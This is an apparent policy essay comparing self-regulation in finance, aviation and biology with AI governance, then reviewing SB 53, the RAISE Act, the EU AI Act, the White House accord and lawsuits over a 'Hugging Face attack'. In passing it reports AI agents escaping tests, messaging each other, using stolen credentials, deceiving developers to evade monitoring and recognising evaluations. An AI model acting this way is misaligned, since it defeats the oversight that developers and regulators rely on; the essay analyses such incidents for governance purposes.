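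Bernard Madoff's fraud lasted for decades. He ran a respected brokerage that NASD inspected regularly, and he had served on NASD's board and chaired NASDAQ. In another part of the firm, he managed clients' money, where he invented the trades and paid old investors with new investors' money. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

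FINRA said it had no authority over investment advice, where Madoff's fraud took place. A review committee it set up agreed that FINRA's powers were limited, but found that its examiners had come across suspicious facts and should have pursued them. The SEC did have authority over investment advice, but it also missed the fraud. Its inspector general counted six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, and concluded that investigators could have exposed him by checking with outside parties whether his trades had taken place.

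An AI standards body could make both mistakes. If its authority covered only models awaiting release, it would miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. And evaluators who saw only the records a company selected would be in much the same position as the SEC's investigators were with Madoff.

FINRA also seems reluctant to use its powers against large firms. It has expelled many small brokerages but none of the biggest. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG, a consulting firm, thought at least 13 brokerages deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms,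 so it may be inclined to look for faults, but even if it was wrong about most of the 13, restricting none of them is a poor result.

Purely voluntary supervision has done even worse. In 2004 the SEC began letting the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

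### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Since 2009 large manufacturers such as Boeing have chosen and managed these employees themselves.

Boeing's 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this arrangement. New software on the aircraft could push its nose down automatically, based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and let it operate at lower speeds. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The company wanted to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots, and it left the software out of their manual.

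A faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second crash, in Ethiopia the following March, killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

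Boeing employees who checked the company's aircraft for the FAA had a conflict of interest, and in a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and prohibited managers from interfering with their work.

Delegating safety checks to industry doesn't always end badly. From early 2009 until January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person, although manufacturers' employees were checking aircraft throughout. Voluntary measures also helped. Since 1976, for example, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and those who do so promptly usually avoid a penalty. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) concluded in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups had been key to better safety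 in both aviation and nuclear power, and could play an important role in AI. But two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they don't seem to expect industry to manage the risks alone.

An AI regulator would be even more tempted than the FAA to rely on a company's own engineers, because it would have fewer experts and less experience. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. The FAA knew in principle what to ask about the 737 MAX, but an AI regulator might not know what to ask if a developer's staff misunderstood their own model or concealed something about it.

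### Biology

Biologists are the best-known example of researchers who stopped work before anyone was hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria like those in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours, and Berg postponed the experiment when colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread.

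In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that added DNA from animal viruses. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the danger. For riskier experiments they recommended sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments.

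No laboratory is known to have broken the pause, and no epidemic is known to have come from this kind of research. The absence of epidemics is weak evidence that the precautions worked, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than many people had feared. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work in the United States, turned the recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later.

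Compliance became harder once laboratories were competing. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a group at Harvard to copy the gene for insulin, which was expected to be very valuable. The San Francisco team used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public did not hear about the breach for months.

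The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a six-month pause in AI training, slightly shorter than the biologists' pause, and no major laboratory agreed. Berg's colleagues had less to lose, because delaying an experiment meant losing a publication and perhaps a prize. Biotechnology hardly existed as a business, and Genentech, the first big company in the field, was not founded until 1976. Few laboratories did the work, and most of them depended on the same few public funders. AI also has few leading developers, but their commitments to suppliers make a pause far more expensive.

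### What separates success from failure

Four conditions seem to explain most of the difference between the successes and the failures.

| Case | Measurable performance | Shared fate | Expulsion that hurts | Regulator in reserve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes, but the codes set no targets | Partly, through reputation | No | Weak link to the programme | No fall in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
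| INPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, through insurance | Yes | Large improvement, though others share the credit |
| NASD and FINRA | Partly | Weak | Yes, but rarely for large firms | Yes, though the SEC missed Madoff too | Mixed |
| Boeing's delegated checks | Yes, but often only after a crash | Weak | Hard to use against one of two main suppliers | Yes, but slow | Good overall record, with a disastrous exception |
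| The DNA pause | No | Yes, through public fear | Yes, once grants depended on the rules | Yes, from 1976 | The pause held |

Five cases are too few to prove that any one condition is essential. For instance, the DNA pause worked without good measurements, though it lasted only a few months. INPO is the only case that met all four conditions, and it also benefited from little competition in its industry.

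AI companies do badly on measurement. They publish plenty of scores for what their models can do, but there is no agreed measure of how safe the models are, and models can recognise some of the tests. Some useful things can be counted, such as how often agents break out of a test and how long staff take to notice. King and Lenox could study chemical companies only because the law made every large plant report its emissions in the same way, and a similar duty would make AI companies easier to compare. But even a complete count of small incidents would be little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

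AI companies' fates are only partly linked. A serious accident at one could bring strict laws for all, and OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have money at stake in Anthropic's success. But when a developer gets into trouble, its customers can easily move to a competitor, which gives the competitor less reason to help. The closest parallel is probably aircraft manufacturing, where Boeing's problems with the 737 MAX helped Airbus.

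Governments could give AI developers more of a shared fate by copying nuclear liability law. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes research on this idea, including compulsory insurance and limits on what each company would owe. If a law made each of the five leading developers pay up to $50 billion towards a catastrophe that any one of them caused, each would have a strong reason to find out what the other four were doing. The money would not come close to covering the worst disasters, but the shared liability might lead to inspections like INPO's.

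Expulsion would currently do an AI company little harm. A company that left the standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might lose a certificate and some prestige, but it could go on selling its models. Expulsion would do more harm if Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped selling an expelled developer's models through their cloud marketplaces. But all three have invested in Anthropic and have models of their own, and a joint refusal to deal with a competitor could break antitrust law. There are also few developers, and expulsion would remove the one that most needed watching from the authority's oversight. INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, avoided this problem because no nuclear company could realistically leave.

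The last condition is a regulator that can act when pressure from within the industry fails. The American government froze Anthropic's models in 2026, but with export controls designed for other purposes, and no federal agency does for AI what the NRC does for reactors. Such an agency would also have to act much faster than the NRC. More than two years passed between INPO's first reports about Peach Bottom and the order to shut the plant. OpenAI's agents began using stolen Hugging Face credentials just over eight weeks after one of them left its first message for the others.

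## What governments require and whether they would do better

No American agency can halt a dangerous AI model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, but AI companies now face some laws. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) in August 2025, and California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

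| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Generally those above 10²⁵ |
| Companies with the most duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Any company offering such a model in the EU |
| What they publish | Safety framework; risk summary for each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summary of training data; most safety documents go only to the regulator |
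| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | No "undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | No known penalty | None, because the law is not yet in force | No known fine |

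### California

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. This is probably the most useful duty in the law, since OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses.

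The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer has to report it only if the deception clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold.

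This gap may last a while, because the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of covered models and developers, but not to the definition of an incident.

SB 53 is also weaker than its sponsors first intended. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators satisfied opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The audits were the biggest loss, because without them the state relies mostly on what companies choose to write down.

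### Making firms keep their own rules

Both California and New York can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that neither state has to approve the framework first. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of being fined by committing to very little in its framework.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows how regulation can go wrong. Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* how the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law just before it took effect. The new document sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

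Gallagher, drawing on research by a watchdog group called the Midas Project, concludes that Anthropic's detailed commitments are not legally binding, which is mostly right. However, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the attorney general might have a case if Anthropic announced that it was following its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it. The law would not stop the company from openly rewriting the policy, as it did in February.

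A framework can also be too vague to enforce. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's own framework this rating triggered safeguards against misalignment, which the company did not fully apply. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for deciding which reading was correct before the release.

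A case against xAI would have been simpler, had SB 53 been in force. In August 2025 the company published a rule against releasing any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. A court would probably find xAI's limit easier to apply than OpenAI's description of a safeguard, which gives companies a reason to avoid setting numerical limits.

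Supporters of SB 53 can answer that it is only a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the theory that companies know most about their models, so the state should let them design the precautions and then check their claims. In theory, this also produces evidence for better laws later. This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows what the best rules are. But so far California trusts companies much more than it verifies their claims, and a company that writes a framework with little substance won't produce much evidence for later laws.

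### New York and the European Union

New York's law goes further than California's in a few ways. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and made a required payment, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026). That resembles a licence, though filing a form is much easier than proving that a model is safe. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is also a fifth as long as California's. But its definition of an incident, like California's, leaves out thefts of model weights that have not yet hurt anyone.

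New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version, which prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1422*, 2026). Before that version took effect, the state replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. The prohibition would have been hard to apply because the law did not define how much risk was unreasonable, but it would have given the attorney general a way to challenge a dangerous release even if the company had followed its own policy.

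The European rules cover more models because their threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is a tenth of the American one (DLA Piper, 2025). A company that offers a model above the threshold must test it, reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

Most of the detail on the AI Act's requirements is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Companies that sign it write their own frameworks, but they must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. They must report within five days if a model's weights are stolen or the model copies its own weights out of the company, even if nobody has been hurt. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the AI Act, which makes the code different from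 an ordinary voluntary commitment.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Critics of self-governance want regulators to have this kind of power, but the Commission is not known to have used it on a frontier model. According to LawAI, companies may also be unsure which incidents the Commission's reporting rules cover.

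A developer with $50 billion in revenue could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A company at California's revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. In the earlier hypothetical case, where a developer saves $2 billion by skipping a safety test, skipping it would still be profitable after the European fine, but an order to withdraw the model might make it unprofitable.

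### From the June order to the White House accord

The US government first relied on agreements with individual companies. In 2026 its testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, and renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

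In early June, President Trump signed the executive order that set up the first federal review framework. Officials had 60 days to define which models it would cover (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Developers would submit those models up to 30 days before public release. The order explicitly ruled out a licence or any other compulsory approval. Companies still had reason to worry about refusing, because the government used export controls against Anthropic's models that same month.

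On 4 August officials discussed a draft of the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The White House did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. But a small developer needs to know whether the framework covers its model, so it isn't surprising that smaller laboratories were unhappy, as *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported.

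The White House accord followed on 29 September. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not, although both develop models and sell other companies' models to a huge number of customers.

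Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers:

1. controls on each model, including measures to stop it from hacking into systems
2. an internal team that monitors the model's abilities and alignment
3. audits by an independent outsider
4. a committee of independent board members that reviews how well the controls are working

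Nobody announced a penalty for breaking these commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Those agencies can pursue a criminal who uses a model, but that does not address a company that skips an audit.

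The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the six companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical controls |
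| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

Deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has acted, which was hard to do with the 2023 commitments. But these deadlines mostly cover the easy steps. A company must hire an auditor by December 31, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Anthropic and OpenAI already have evaluators working inside, so the hiring deadline requires little of them. It could matter more at xAI, whose safety framework is much weaker.

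The task force may not last long enough to follow up. Its 120 days began when it adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so they end in mid-February, about two weeks after the last deadline. It has commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biology and the control of models, which could lead to firmer measures.

Britain has obtained even weaker promises. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others signed the ten Dumfries House Principles after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland. Developers agreed to build models that are safe, honest and transparent, and to keep humans in control. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They are far too general to determine whether a company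 may release a particular model.

### Congress and the federal investigations

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, and the bill had not become law by early December. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a Great American AI Act in June. Trump opposes federal legislation of this kind. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that advances in technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that agreement was "elusive".

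The politics may soon change, because Democrats will lead the next Congress. LaCasse reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has already asked it to create a separate AI regulator.

Trump did not include the Federal Trade Commission in his list of agencies, but it had already begun its own investigation. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI as it looked for possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported later that month that the commission also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission can punish a company for misleading customers about safety, but it is less clear what it could do about a company that is honest about taking a large risk.

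California has moved faster than the federal government. In August its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers unlawful (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

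The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. The older laws may prove more powerful, because a court that found a public nuisance could order OpenAI to fix its testing, while SB 53 provides only for a fine. But under nuisance law a judge would have to work out what safe testing of an AI agent involves, and few judges would claim that expertise.

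### Lobbying for and against binding rules

AI companies have helped weaken some laws and pass others. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill stricter than the later SB 53, and eight of the state's members of Congress, unusually, intervened in the debate. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The following year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to European or federal arrangements.

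SB 53 includes a limited version of that idea. The state can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, but only if the federal standard is roughly as strict as the state's or stricter.

Technology firms, executives and investors also fund campaign groups on both sides of the debate over AI laws. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman donated as an individual, so his donation doesn't prove what OpenAI wants, but it was hard for legislators to ignore. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

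By June 2026 OpenAI wanted Congress to write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This might be a real change of mind, but it would also suit a company that would rather follow one modest national law than wait for fifty states to write stricter ones. Either way, the proposal would extend the states' rules to the whole country, including their reliance on frameworks that companies write themselves.

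### Staff and access

Governments are short of people who understand frontier models. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, about three months before its law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, reportedly lost the job of director at the federal testing centre after four days.

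The companies can also hire the people governments need. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic and an adviser on the paper has joined OpenAI. Governments can't match researchers' pay at a company that has just listed its shares, though they may attract some who would rather work for the public.

A government may, however, know more about weapons than any company. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that only the federal government has access to classified intelligence, and the government also has expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An AI company can test whether a model answers difficult questions about viruses, but it can't easily find out which answers would help an actual weapons programme. So the usual claim that companies have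 the expertise is right about how models work but partly wrong about the harm models could do.

Governments can also demand information. The California Attorney General's Office states in its complaint against OpenAI that the company recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public knew of far fewer incidents. Some may have been minor, and the number comes from one side of a lawsuit. But METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the attack by agreement with OpenAI, could not insist on a full count.

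Bonta also had difficulty getting information from OpenAI. His office complains that the company answered its subpoenas with a small amount of public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A court can eventually force a company to produce more, and punish it for refusing. This is slower than having METR's staff read files inside the company with its permission, but the company can't end the investigation by withdrawing permission.

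### Secrecy

The public may learn less from a regulator than from a company that decides to be open. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. New York's incident reports are also exempt from its records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out. California will publish an anonymized annual summary starting in January 2027. By contrast, Anthropic published long accounts of its models' break-ins within days of finding them.

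Some of this secrecy is sensible. A report on how an agent escaped from a test could help a criminal make another one escape, and companies are more willing to report problems that won't appear in the newspapers. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether a regulator is doing its job. A regulator could publish the number of incidents at each named company, with their severity and how long staff took to notice them, without explaining how any of them happened.

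### Political pressure

A government can also push a company to be less careful. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

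This dispute seriously challenges the assumption that public control is safer. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, although a developer without that ability would struggle to correct a dangerous model. A military has legitimate reasons not to want a supplier deciding how its equipment works. But a company watching the case would learn that it can lose government business by insisting on a safety limit.

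The federal government has also tried to weaken state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The following March, the White House asked Congress to override state laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, as Gallagher notes. The federal government could also weaken SB 53 through its agencies' contracts with developers, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with such a contract.

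Political pressure is a better argument for several regulators than for none. The US government could not make the EU withdraw its rules, and California sued OpenAI seven weeks after Trump praised the industry's self-policing. A federal agency with sole power to approve models would be more efficient, but it would also give one administration more power that it could misuse.

### Speed

Legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it will take effect about a year and a half later. In the same period, Anthropic considered one of its models too dangerous for general release, then began selling that model's successors.

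Officials can move much faster when they use powers they already have. The government froze Anthropic's models overnight with export controls. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, which is slower than a security team but much faster than a legislature. Most of the delay therefore comes from creating new powers, and a government that creates them only after a catastrophe will be too late to prevent it.

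A company can still change its rules faster than any regulator. OpenAI, for example, has a 30-minute limit for deciding whether to pause an agent after a severe alert. No law could have specified that number in advance, and no government could watch every test closely enough to enforce it by the minute. Companies will have to run that kind of control whatever the law requires, but a regulator could check afterwards whether they paused when they were supposed to.

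### Binding every firm

The strongest advantage of a law is that it applies even to firms that haven't agreed to it. In the earlier example, there was about a 55% chance that none of the six firms would have a serious lapse in five years. If a clumsy law only halved each firm's yearly risk, from 2% to 1%, that chance would rise to 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The voluntary agreement among five of the firms gave a better chance, about 80%, if the sixth carried on as before, but a much worse one, about 52%, if the sixth raced ahead.

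A mediocre law can be better than a good agreement when one firm is reckless. If every firm is fairly careful, the law's advantage mostly disappears and its mistakes matter more. The firms' safety grades in 2026 ranged from C+ to F, so the first situation looks more likely.

Current laws have only part of this advantage. SB 53 binds a large developer even if it refused to sign the White House accord, provided it has trained a big enough model. But a developer that copied a frontier model's abilities with much less computing power could fall below the threshold. According to the law's findings, smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and California may then need another law. A law that makes each firm follow its own framework also doesn't bind them all to the same standard. It can hold Anthropic and xAI only to what each has promised, so the firm that promised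 least is the least constrained.
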